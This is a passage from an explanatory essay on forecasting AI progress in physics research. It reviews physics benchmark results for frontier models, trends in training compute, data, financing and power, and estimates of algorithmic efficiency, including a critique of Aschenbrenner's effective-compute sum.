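Another way to find the starting point is to have people write new problems and then check the answers with them. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, did this in October with 50 problems across theoretical physics, from fluid flow to quantum gravity. They asked experts for the hardest problems they could think of that were relevant to current research, had a checkable answer that nobody could guess, and had no published solution. They didn't reject problems that AI could solve, so the collection should be closer to ordinary research calculations than one built to defeat the models.

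Most contributors adapted a calculation from one of their recent papers. One problem concerns how information escapes from a black hole. The published calculation is for a universe with five dimensions, and the problem is to redo it in four. A physicist has to find the paper, understand it, rewrite its equations, and solve them numerically without errors at points where they diverge. This took one of the paper's authors about a day. Chandra and colleagues estimate that a typical problem would take a world expert a day or less without AI, and experts in neighbouring specialties considerably longer.

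The group tested five agents on two tracks. Agents could run code on both, but could search the web only on the realistic track, not the isolated one. The group had replaced algebraic symbols with specific values, so almost every answer was a number or a list of numbers, and the PHYBench problem of two equal expressions could hardly arise.

GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with web search, at an average cost of $2.33 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash 34, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 27 and GLM 5.3 21. Without web search, the scores were 46, 46, 31, 25 and 26, in the same order. The five agents' combined score was almost the same in both cases, 177 out of 250 with search and 174 without. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature, since many problems depend on detailed formulas from papers. A person couldn't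 understand the notation in some of the problems without looking it up.

The human solutions were less reliable than Astra's. The group at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but when the contributors checked these, they found subtle errors in their own work, and Astra had been right every time. (Kagan-Kans's figure of nearly 90% for Astra on day-long problems may be an earlier score on this collection, from before those corrections.) As in the Yale audit, only the disagreements were checked. This one-sided procedure does less harm here, because a model is very unlikely to match a wrong answer such as 0.7316 by accident. Astra failed only one problem, which no other agent solved either. The task was to find a differential equation that produces a given curve, and the solution depends partly on a play on the question's wording.

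The main weakness is that each agent attempted each problem only once per track. The standard 95% interval is about 90% to nearly 100% for a score of 49 out of 50, and 81% to 97% for 46 out of 50, so the evidence that Astra is better than Opus is weak. A single run can also be misleading. GLM did worse with web search than without, largely because it made a sign error early in a group of linked problems and carried it through the rest. There is some risk of leakage, because a few contributors had used AI tools to work out their solutions. The group also later found two prompts that didn't fully specify their conventions. These problems don't change the broad result that, by autumn 2026, the best agents could do nearly all of the self-contained calculations that a specialist would count as a day's work.

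### Whole projects

Physicists spend only part of their time on calculations with a known answer. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested the rest of the job in November with 56 tasks that 42 physicists based on their own research. Each original project took at least two weeks, and the physicists reported an average of about 270 days. An AI agent gets a short brief like one a professor might give at the start of a project. It then has up to ten hours to read the literature, choose a method, carry out the work, and submit numerical results and a paper.

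A program checks the numbers, and a second AI agent judges the paper and the working against criteria that the task's author wrote. Some criteria are blockers, and an agent that fails one fails the task even if all its numbers are right. Each model tried every task three times, which makes 168 attempts.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best and passed 46 of its attempts, or 27.4%. GPT-6 Astra passed 23.2%. With margins of more than six points on each score, the order of the two is uncertain, but the gap between these scores and the ones for calculation is enormous:

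| Model | TheoPhysEval with web search | TheoPhysEval without | FrontierPhysics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 92% | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92% | 92% | 27.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68% | 62% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 54% | 50% | 3.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 42% | 52% | 4.2% |

GPT-5.6-Sol, which scored 87.5% on the corrected CritPt, passed 7.1%. Part of the gap comes from the strict pass mark. If grading had counted only the numbers, Opus 5.5 would have passed 45.8% of its attempts and Astra 39.3%.

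Flawed marking explains only a few of Astra's failures. Contributors and organisers read all 168 of its attempts at a slightly lower effort setting and found nine that had been wrongly marked as failures, enough to raise its pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%. The organisers then fixed the faulty tasks and reran or regraded the affected attempts. Reviewers tagged 48% of the failures with a lack of rigour, 34% with poor physical intuition and 27% with weak use of the literature, and a single failure could have several tags. A typical lapse in rigour was to check a result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption. Gaps in knowledge and wrong calculations were less common, which is one reason why near-perfect calculation has not yet led to breakthroughs.

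It's harder to say how well a human would do. In the 33 tasks where contributors supplied their own paper, those papers earned an average of 96.2% on the criteria for judging papers. But the contributors had written the criteria themselves, and a good physicist from a neighbouring field might score much lower.

A narrower study from October, which tested slightly older models, supports the same conclusion. *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (Mao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) derived 50 tasks from published papers, mostly about how intense or extremely short laser pulses affect matter. The agent gets a research question and has to decide what evidence would answer it. An automated grader gives up to ten points for separate pieces of the work and decides whether the whole investigation settles the question. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average of 6.29 points, but it fully settled the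 question in only 32.7% of attempts, compared with 22.7% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 0.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even among the 229 attempts by all seven models that earned at least eight points, 36% left the question open. These figures are less precise than they look, because human experts agreed with the automated grader on only 76% of the criteria tied to settling the question.

Mao and colleagues also ran each task three times, which helps show where the uncertainty in a score comes from. Claude Opus 5 solved 50% of the tasks at least once and 18% all three times. If every task had been equally hard, its 32.7% success rate would have given about 70% and 3.5% instead. So the tasks differ a lot in difficulty, and the model can do some reliably and others hardly ever.

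Let $p$ be the model's chance of success on a given task. Its average is 0.327, the average of $p^3$ is 0.18, and the average of $(1-p)^3$ is 0.50. Expanding the last of these gives an average $p^2$ of about 0.22. The variance between tasks, $V_t$, is then about 0.113, and the variance between runs of the same task, $V_r$, is about 0.107. For $n$ tasks with $k$ runs each, the standard error of the score is

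$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{V_t + V_r/k}{n}}$$

With 50 tasks, this is 6.6 points for one run and 5.5 for three, and it stays above 4.8 however many runs are added. Running 200 such tasks once each would bring it down to 3.3. Writing more problems can therefore reduce it further than repeating a small benchmark many times.

A forecaster has to decide which of these abilities to project. Models already score above 90% on self-contained calculations, so the benchmarks can show little further progress. They score around 25% on whole projects, and that trend is based on barely a few months of data.

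### Checking a starting point

Before using a physics score as the first point of a forecast, it is worth checking five things.

- Find out when the questions and answers became public, and whether the model could have trained on them. A search for identical strings of words misses paraphrases and translations. A better test is to change the numbers in some questions, work out the new answers and see whether the score falls. Turning off web search prevents an agent from looking up an answer but not from remembering it.
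- Have an expert solve a random sample of the questions without seeing the answer key, and include questions that the model got right. The share of faulty answers sets the test's real ceiling, as on MMLU.
- Read some of the rejected answers. For algebraic answers, putting in numbers is a quick way to see whether two expressions agree. If an LLM does the marking, repeat some of it with one from another company. When You and colleagues tried Opus 5.5 as a second judge, it was more lenient towards Claude models.
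- Note whether the model could run code or search the web, how long it had, and how much reasoning effort it used. GPT-5.6-Sol's 7.1% on FrontierPhysics falls to 4.2% at the next effort setting down. Artificial Analysis runs the original CritPt without tools and CritPt v2 with code execution, so anyone who joins the two series will see a jump that is partly due to the tools.
- Ask how many problems and how many runs lie behind the score, and whether it is an average or the best of several tries. Opus 5.5 passed 27.4% of its attempts at FrontierPhysics but passed 44.6% of the tasks at least once, and a headline could truthfully use either number.

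## Projecting compute and data

A forecast starts from a physics score, and how far the trend can be extended depends on how much compute and data companies will have for training. The usual reference is Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Brown's employer. Epoch measured how fast each input had been growing, looked for the causes, and assumed the growth would continue unless something obvious stood in the way. It found that the compute used for notable models had grown four to five times a year since 2010. If that trend continues, the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the compute of the leading models of 2025, or about $10^{29}$ FLOP. The largest AI cluster of 2020 would take more than 3,000 years to do that many operations.

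### How long a thousandfold increase takes

If compute multiplies by $g$ every year, the time it takes to multiply by a factor $F$ is

$$t = \frac{\ln F}{\ln g}$$

At 4.5 times a year, a factor of 1,000 takes $6.91/1.50$, or about 4.6 years, which runs from mid-2025 to early 2030.

The starting value matters as much as the rate. The largest training run that Epoch AI had been able to size by July 2026 was xAI's Grok 4, from mid-2025, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. From there to $10^{29}$ is a factor of only 200, so the projection has some slack in it:

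| Growth per year | Years for a factor of 1,000 | Date of a $10^{29}$ FLOP run, starting from Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | 4.3 | late 2028 |
| 4.5× | 4.6 | start of 2029 |
| 4× | 5.0 | spring 2029 |
| 3× | 6.3 | spring 2030 |
| 2.5× | 7.5 | spring 2031 |
| 1.5× | 17.0 | 2038 |

The last row is roughly what better chips alone would deliver if spending on them stopped rising.

Growth will probably slow somewhat even if nothing goes wrong, because training runs can't keep getting longer. At some point, a company that starts later with better chips and methods may still finish first. Epoch AI puts the economic limit on run length at about nine months and estimates that the trend will reach it around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, measured in orders of magnitude. Without that third, growth would fall from 5 times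 a year to $5^{2/3}$, or about 2.9 times. In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, Yafah Edelman, the group's head of data, gave a similar figure of 2.5 to 3 times a year and still expected a $10^{29}$ run by the end of the decade. The table roughly supports this, since 2.6 times a year would be just enough.

It is hard to know whether the old rate has held since Grok 4. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still gives a rate of 5 times a year since 2020. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed models is limited after early 2025, so the most recent part of the trend is based on very little data.

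Existing hardware could support a training run on the old trend line, though nobody outside the companies knows whether one has happened. Epoch measures data centres by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match them, and the largest known one, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, equals about 1.5 million. An H100 can do roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second. Running for 90 days at 40% of that speed, Colossus 2 could complete a training run of nearly $5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, ten times the compute used to train Grok 4. Growth of 5 times a year, the old trend, would require about that much by late 2026.

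By the same arithmetic, a run of $10^{29}$ FLOP would take the equivalent of 32 million H100s for three months. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by the end of 2025, across all companies and purposes. If that stock grows by a factor of 2.3 a year, as *AI in 2030* assumes, it would reach about 560 million by the end of 2029, and the run would occupy 6% of it.

### Power and cost

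Epoch's growth rates have moved up since the 2025 report, most of all for cost:

| | 2025 figure | Late-2026 figure |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4–5× a year | 5× a year |
| Cost of training a frontier model | 2.5× a year | 3.5× a year |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.3× a year | 1.49× a year |

The newer figures are more consistent with each other. Growth in compute should roughly equal growth in spending multiplied by growth in compute per dollar, and $3.5 \times 1.49$ is 5.2, close to the measured 5. The older figures give only 3.3, well short of 4 to 5. The figures cover different periods and samples, so an exact match is unlikely, but a forecaster who used the 2025 cost trend would have underestimated the cost of compute.

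*AI in 2030* projects that the power drawn by the largest runs will keep growing 2.1 times a year and reach about 10 gigawatts by 2030, more than all but the largest power stations produce. OpenAI's own figures allow a rough check. The company ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts of data centres, which Epoch converts to about 1.7 million H100s, or 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, 32 million H100s would need 36 gigawatts. But OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year while its power has grown threefold, so its compute per watt has risen by about a third a year. Four more years of this would reduce the requirement to 11 gigawatts, close to Epoch's projection.

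However, the *AI in 2030* estimate of about $200 billion for such a cluster looks too low. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* now gives $38 billion as the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put it at up to $50 billion, according to The Information. At those prices, ten gigawatts would cost $380 billion to $500 billion, about twice the original estimate.

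Brown has remarked that the cost of training is still small beside US GDP. For a single run, this is right. Suppose that one costs $500 million, counting only the part of the chips' working life that it uses up. One per cent of a $30 trillion economy is $300 billion, or 600 times as much. At 2.7 times a year, the cost of a run gets there in

$$\frac{\ln 600}{\ln 2.7} \approx 6.4 \text{ years}$$

At the older trend of 2.5 times a year, the cost would grow 600-fold and reach 1% of the economy in 7.0 years. At the newer trend of 3.5 times a year, it would get there in 5.1 years. Growing from 1% to 10% of the economy would then take another 2.3 years at 2.7 times a year.

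The remark no longer holds for the industry as a whole. Epoch expects investment in AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, about 3% of US GDP. Companies use most of those chips to serve customers or run smaller experiments, but large training runs depend on the same factories, sites and lenders.

### How much text a larger run needs

A company with more compute can train a bigger model, or train on more text, or both. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find the best split, and found that the two should grow in about the same proportion, with roughly 20 tokens for every parameter. Putting $D = 20N$ into the earlier formula $C \approx 6ND$ gives

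$$D \approx \sqrt{\frac{20\,C}{6}} \approx 1.8\sqrt{C}$$

The compute-optimal rule is that training text grows as the square root of compute, so a run with 1,000 times the compute uses only about 32 times the text. For a run of $10^{29}$ FLOP, the rule gives about 580 trillion tokens.

Epoch estimates that there are between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens of public text written by people. A single training run in 2030 would use more than half of this text if the high estimate is right, and would need nearly six times as much as exists if the low one is.

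Companies use more text than the rule recommends, mostly because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run for millions of customers than a larger model of the same ability. With compute growing by a factor of 4.5 a year, the rule implies that datasets should grow by a factor of 2.1 a year, but Epoch measured 2.7. At the measured rate, text would multiply by 96 in the 4.6 years it takes compute to multiply by 1,000. With 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20, a $10^{29}$ FLOP run would need 1,300 trillion tokens, which is above even the high estimate.

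Human-written text will probably run out before the end of the decade, though the date is uncertain. *AI in 2030* says it could plausibly run out before 2027, whereas Epoch AI's own summary of the report, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, says there is enough to last until at least 2027.

The simplest remedy is to train on the same text more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to about four passes through a dataset are nearly as good as fresh text, and that further passes soon add very little. Four passes would raise the low estimate to the equivalent of 400 trillion tokens.

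Images, audio and video are a second source of data. Epoch estimates that they might enlarge the public stock tenfold or more, counting tokens as current models do. That count doesn't measure how much a model would learn about mathematics or physics from a thousand hours of video, and Epoch is unsure whether companies would find it worthwhile to continue training on such data.

### Data that models generate

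Companies can also have models write training data, and generating enough of it is not the difficulty. OpenAI's models were already producing about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or 37 trillion a year. Producing 580 trillion tokens would take 16 years at that pace, but less than two years at ten times the pace.

The main constraint on synthetic data is quality. A model that trains on its own unfiltered output mostly relearns what it had already learned, including its mistakes. The output becomes useful when something else adds information, such as a checker that removes wrong answers, as happens in reinforcement learning. Epoch cites an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, started from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and solutions when it trained its R1 reasoning model, and that these led to trillions of tokens of generated text, or something like 100,000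 for each human token.

Reinforcement learning weakens the link between compute and text, because the compute-optimal rule covers only pre-training. If half the compute of a $10^{29}$ run went into reinforcement learning, the text requirement would fall from 580 trillion tokens to about 410 trillion. Compute could therefore keep growing even if the supply of human text did not. It is less certain that ability would keep growing at the same rate, since it would then depend on the supply of good problems.

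The supply of problems with trustworthy answers is a particular worry for physics. A programmer can write a set of tests once and use it to check any number of attempts automatically. A research-level physics problem with a trustworthy answer takes a specialist about a day to produce, going by the problems that Chandra and colleagues collected, so ten thousand of them would take one person over 40 years. A company that spends billions on chips could easily afford that work, but there are few suitable specialists. A training set with as many flaws as CMT-Benchmark and CritPt would also often penalize a model for correct answers.

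More physics text won't solve the problem either. If the research literature amounts to two million papers of 15,000 tokens each, it would contain 30 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the low estimate for all text. The leading models also seem to have memorised much of it already.

The other scarce kind of data comes from instruments. Epoch expects specialist data to matter most where no other training data can substitute for it and where collecting it takes special knowledge or equipment. Its example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which needed structures that laboratories had already determined by experiment. Much of condensed matter physics also depends on experimental measurements, which larger training runs and better ways of reusing text can't supply.

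### Whether the money lasts

Compute can keep growing if text runs out, but not if money does. The argument that money will run short before 2030 starts with the five large cloud companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle). According to Epoch AI, their capital spending has grown about 70% a year since early 2023, while the cash from their operations has grown 23%. If these trends continue, their combined spending would overtake that cash around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's spending had already overtaken its cash flow by the spring, while Microsoft's wouldn't until 2028. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after such investment, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year.

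Wall Street analysts don't expect the growth in hyperscalers' capital spending to last. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending of $777 billion in 2026 and a consensus forecast of about $1.1 trillion for 2027, then almost no growth up to 2030. If this is right, the compute these companies add each year would soon grow only as fast as chips improve, about 50% a year.

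Such forecasts have been far too low before. The forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to Reuters figures cited by The Next Web. Companies that outspend their cash flow can also borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which announced the programme when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI compute.

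The terms of the loans are less reassuring than the total. Investors lent $34.5 billion for the chips, and Broadcom, which profits when more of them are deployed, agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of it if Anthropic stops paying. The interest rate is 5.75% on the largest part of that $30 billion and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support, which also ranks last for repayment. So lenders are willing mainly when a richer company backs the borrower. A 10-gigawatt cluster would need about eight times as much money as the whole programme has raised.

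Money looks sufficient to keep compute growing at the old pace of 4 times a year for the next year or two, but sustaining that pace until 2030 would be much harder. Epoch calculates that once the leading labs can no longer take chips from other users, capital spending would have to more than double annually, even with better chips. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, over a quarter of today's US economy. That would be affordable only if AI were already greatly speeding up economic growth.

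### Chips and electricity

Chip production is growing more slowly than the largest training runs have grown. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that newly sold computing capacity has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Training runs also compete with customers for these chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve them is growing three- to fourfold.

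Training runs can grow faster than the industry's installed computing capacity for a while by using a larger share of it. In 2025 the biggest runs used about 2.5%. If runs grow 4.5 times a year and capacity 2.3 times, that share nearly doubles every year and reaches 100% after 5.5 years, around the start of 2031. No company could get all the world's chips, so the trend would end sooner. If the practical maximum is a quarter of capacity, it ends around the start of 2029. A run of $10^{29}$ FLOP would still fit well within that limit.

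Serving customers need not reduce the compute available for training, because a better-trained model needs less compute per answer. *AI in 2030* gives the example of a lab that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for answering, which could get the same results by using 10 for each, cutting the total from 101 to 20. This tradeoff is an estimate from past models, but it gives labs a strong reason to keep increasing compute for both.

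Electricity is more likely to delay a large run than to prevent it. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so the sites for a 2030 run must be under construction by 2028. Epoch doubts that power will limit training before then, citing solar panels with batteries, off-grid gas generators, and training spread over several sites. OpenAI expects to have more than 10 gigawatts in total during 2027. It may not get that much, but the required amount is no longer far beyond what a single company intends to build.

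### Deliberate delay

People can also choose to slow down, as Anthropic did in November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, and said it would wait longer if necessary. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the decision.

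A six-week delay makes little difference to a compute trend. If compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by a factor of 1.2 in six weeks, so a lab that falls six weeks behind has 17% less compute than it would have had. The effect on ability may be smaller still. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this setback. The estimate comes from a simulation with many uncertain assumptions, but even if it were too low by a factor of five, the setback would be about two weeks.

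Rules that applied to every company and every new model would matter more. Amodei proposes requiring labs to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get a similar result for superintelligence, but they use the same AI Futures Project model as Lifland, so the agreement adds little evidence.

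A long halt would need governments, and some people in the industry want that option to exist. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. If the United States imposed a limit, others could not quickly continue the trend at the same scale. According to Epoch AI's *Publications* page, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. $P(T)$, the probability that the trends hold, takes the chance of such a limit into account.

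## Projecting algorithmic progress

A lab with no new chips can still train a better model next year, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. Algorithmic progress is the fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If last year's method took $10^{24}$ FLOP to reach some prediction error and this year's takes a third of that, the efficiency gain is a factor of three. Multiplying a model's actual compute $C$ by the efficiency gain $G$ since some reference date gives its effective compute:

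$$C_{\text{eff}} = C \times G$$

A run with ten times the compute and three times the efficiency of an older one therefore counts as 30 times larger. Outsiders can estimate $C$ from the chips used and how long they ran, but they have to infer $G$ from the results of models that also differed in size and data, and the estimates vary greatly.

### Estimating efficiency from past models

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered the published results of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on a few standard collections of text, and fitted a scaling law that includes the calendar year $Y$:

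$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-b(Y-Y_0)}$$

If $a$ and $b$ were zero, only more parameters ($N$) or more tokens ($D$) could reduce the error. Positive values mean that a newer model has a lower error than an older one of the same size trained on the same amount of text. One year of progress then has the same effect as multiplying $N$ by $e^{a/\alpha}$ and $D$ by $e^{b/\beta}$. Since compute is roughly $6ND$, the yearly gain in efficiency is the product of these two factors.

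The fit gave a halving of the required compute every 8.4 months, or a gain of 2.7 times a year. The 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Compounded over four years, the slow end gives a gain of 10 times and the fast end 1,600 times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still relies on a 2024 estimate of 2 to 6 times a year.

Ho and colleagues calculated that better methods were equivalent to 22,000 times more compute between 2014 and 2023, but they saw no gain that large in their data. Labs adopted better methods and used more compute at the same time, so it is hard to separate the two effects with a statistical fit. The fit also can't distinguish better algorithms from better training text.

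### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT tried to find the 22,000-fold saving in compute by experiment. They took a small modern Transformer, the type of network behind today's leading LLMs, and undid the past decade's improvements one at a time. Most saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings gave 21.7, but the combined saving was only 7.9 because the improvements' effects partly overlapped.

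They then compared Transformers of different sizes with LSTMs, the older networks that read text one token at a time and carry a running memory forward. At a fairly high error, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. At a lower error, it needed 29 times less. The reason is that its error falls along a steeper line. Suppose the excess error is $aC^{-\alpha_1}$ for the old method and $bC^{-\alpha_2}$ for the new one, with $\alpha_2 > \alpha_1$. Setting the two equal gives

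$$\frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{new}}} \propto C_{\text{new}}^{\,\alpha_2/\alpha_1 - 1}$$

The saving grows with the size of the run, even if nobody discovers anything further.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these lines to the budgets of 2023. They estimated gains of 352 times from the switch to Transformers, 3.7 times from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, and 2.6 times from everything else they included, which multiply to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the total comes from the first two changes, whose benefit depends on scale. The total is uncertain because the largest networks in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes a total of 6,930 for the same work, apparently from an earlier version, but the part that doesn't depend on scale is about 2.6 in both.

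Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a lab trained a larger model of the same modern design every year and invented nothing, its efficiency would grow 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to an ordinary Transformer. A forecaster who starts from a scaling law for Transformers and then adds an efficiency trend measured against LSTMs therefore counts the Transformer's steeper scaling slope twice.

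The measured efficiency gain also slows when compute growth does. The 63% annual gain applies when compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, so the gain rises roughly as $C^{0.35}$. If compute grew by a factor of only 2.5 a year, the gain would be 37%, and annual growth in effective compute would fall from a factor of 6.7 to 3.4. Treating the two rates as independent would instead give a factor of 4.1 ($2.5 \times 1.63$).

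### Why the estimates disagree

Later estimates range from less than 2× a year to 60×, mostly because they measure different things. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach holds the data and model size fixed and gets 1.6× a year, an estimate that excludes any benefit from better text. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from the falling price of a given test score among open models, removes the effect of cheaper hardware, and attributes about 3× a year to algorithms. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Amodei guessed 4× a year in 2025. The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the cheapest model so far to reach each level of ability.

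| What the estimate measures | Gain per year | Gain over four years |
|---|---|---|
| New methods at fixed data and model size | 1.6× | 7× |
| Compute for a fixed prediction error | 2.7× | about 50× |
| Price of a fixed test score, after hardware | 3× | 81× |
| Amodei's guess | 4× | 256× |
| Least compute to match an ability already reached | 60× | 13 million× |

The sixtyfold figure measures progress in catching up to existing models, which is easier than advancing the frontier. A company that is catching up can copy known methods and train on text generated by stronger models. This rate may be right for predicting when a cheap model will match GPT-6 Astra at physics calculations, but it is wrong for predicting when any model will surpass Astra. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes advances at the frontier mainly to compute and finds that technical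 progress has its largest effects behind the frontier.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates nearly tenfold, and that most of the gain may come from better data. For forecasts about the frontier, a reasonable central range for algorithmic progress is a factor of 2 to 4 per year, though 1.6 is a serious possibility.

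### Aschenbrenner's sum

Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, combined these trends in a way that many later forecasters copied. He took half an order of magnitude a year from compute and another half from algorithmic efficiency. Adding orders of magnitude means multiplying factors:

$$10^{0.5} \times 10^{0.5} = 10$$

Effective compute therefore grows tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold in four years. His best guess for the end of 2027 was higher, about five orders of magnitude above GPT-4, because he thought companies might build clusters faster than the trend. He gave a range of three to six. By the same measure, GPT-4 was 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude above GPT-2, so he expected another improvement of about that size.

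He left a third source of progress out of the total. He called it "unhobbling", meaning the removal of obvious handicaps from a model that already has the underlying ability, for example by letting it run code or reason step by step before it answers. He cited evidence that people preferred the answers of a small model trained on human feedback to those of a model over 100 times larger without that training. He also reported that step-by-step reasoning helped on mathematics as much as a more than tenfold increase in compute, and that an Epoch survey put the typical gain from techniques such as tool use at the equivalent of 5 to 30 times the compute.

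Aschenbrenner was right not to multiply these figures too. Doing so would add about four more orders of magnitude, but the first figure measures what people prefer to read, and the others partly overlap. Suppose a model solves 60 problems out of 100 and fails 30 because of arithmetic slips. Letting it run code fixes those 30, and so does letting it reason longer and check its work. Either change alone raises the score to 90, and making both changes still gives 90.

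His efficiency term has a similar problem. He supports it partly with the falling prices of AI models, which also reflect cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. He also includes at least a threefold gain from better balancing model size and the amount of training text. Anyone who converts effective compute into performance with a scaling law that already assumes this balance counts the gain twice.

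Compute and efficiency gains were together forecast to add five orders of magnitude between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the end of 2027. On a straight line, that implies about 3.9 by early December 2026. Aschenbrenner put GPT-4's training at $8 \times 10^{24}$ to $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, so Grok 4, the largest training run with a public estimate, used 1.1 to 1.8 orders of magnitude more compute. Efficiency gains of 1.6 to 4 times a year would have added 0.8 to 2.2 since GPT-4's release, for a total of 1.9 to 4.0. If a lab has already run a cluster as large as Colossus 2 for three months, the total is 2.9 to 5.0. The forecast 3.9 is near the top of the first range and well within the second, and nobody outside the labs knows which range applies.

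His forecasts of what models would do are easier to check. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, reviewed them in May 2026 and judged the method unusually well calibrated. Aschenbrenner had expected GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, to be solved within one or two model generations. The best score then was about 60%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has since scored 94.3% on the test's hardest subset. He had also expected models to improve greatly by reasoning for longer, three months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model.

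These successes support the sum less than they seem to, because a good part of the progress came from gains Aschenbrenner left out of it. On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI's o1 scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o, although the two had the same prediction error. Aschenbrenner foresaw that kind of gain, but a forecaster who used only his sum would have missed it.

### Why reasoning models broke the trend

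Until 2024, labs turned more compute into more ability mainly by pre-training bigger models on more text. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems gave them another way, and the resulting models could also use more compute on each answer. The old trend covered only pre-training, so it included neither change. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Ho and Berg that the shift was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though the models cost much more to run. At 2.7 times a year, algorithmic progress would take over two years to produce the same gain.

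Epoch found that progress on its index accelerated by 90%, from 8.2 points a year to 15.5, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Frontier AI Capability Growth Has Nearly Doubled in Pace Since Early 2024*. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend for two years would have predicted a rise of 16 points and seen a rise of 31.

Part of that speed may be temporary. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the compute used for pre-training and grows tenfold every six months. It matches pre-training compute within a year, and can then grow only as fast as the total compute budget. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, labs including OpenAI and Anthropic indicated in early 2025 that they couldn't sustain their rate of growth in reinforcement learning.

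Aschenbrenner came close to forecasting the jump. He cited the board game Hex, where a program with a tenth of the training could play as well by using about 16 times more compute during play. He suggested that a modest amount of reinforcement learning might teach language models to plan and correct their own mistakes. But he gave no date, and he estimated that the full benefit could be worth 1,000 times more training compute, which is 100 times the later estimate for the first reasoning models. He also listed long-term memory and computer use as likely improvements, but did not indicate which would come first.

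A forecaster can still allow for jumps without knowing what they will be. Ho and colleagues estimate that the Transformer was worth 7.2 times the compute, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7, which makes it comparable to the shift to reasoning. Two such jumps between 2012 and 2024 is one every six years. If they come at random, the chance of at least one in the next four years is

$$1 - e^{-4/6} \approx 49\%$$

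Two events are far too few to estimate a rate reliably, but about 50% is a better guess than the zero implied by a smooth trend line.

### Whether better methods need more compute

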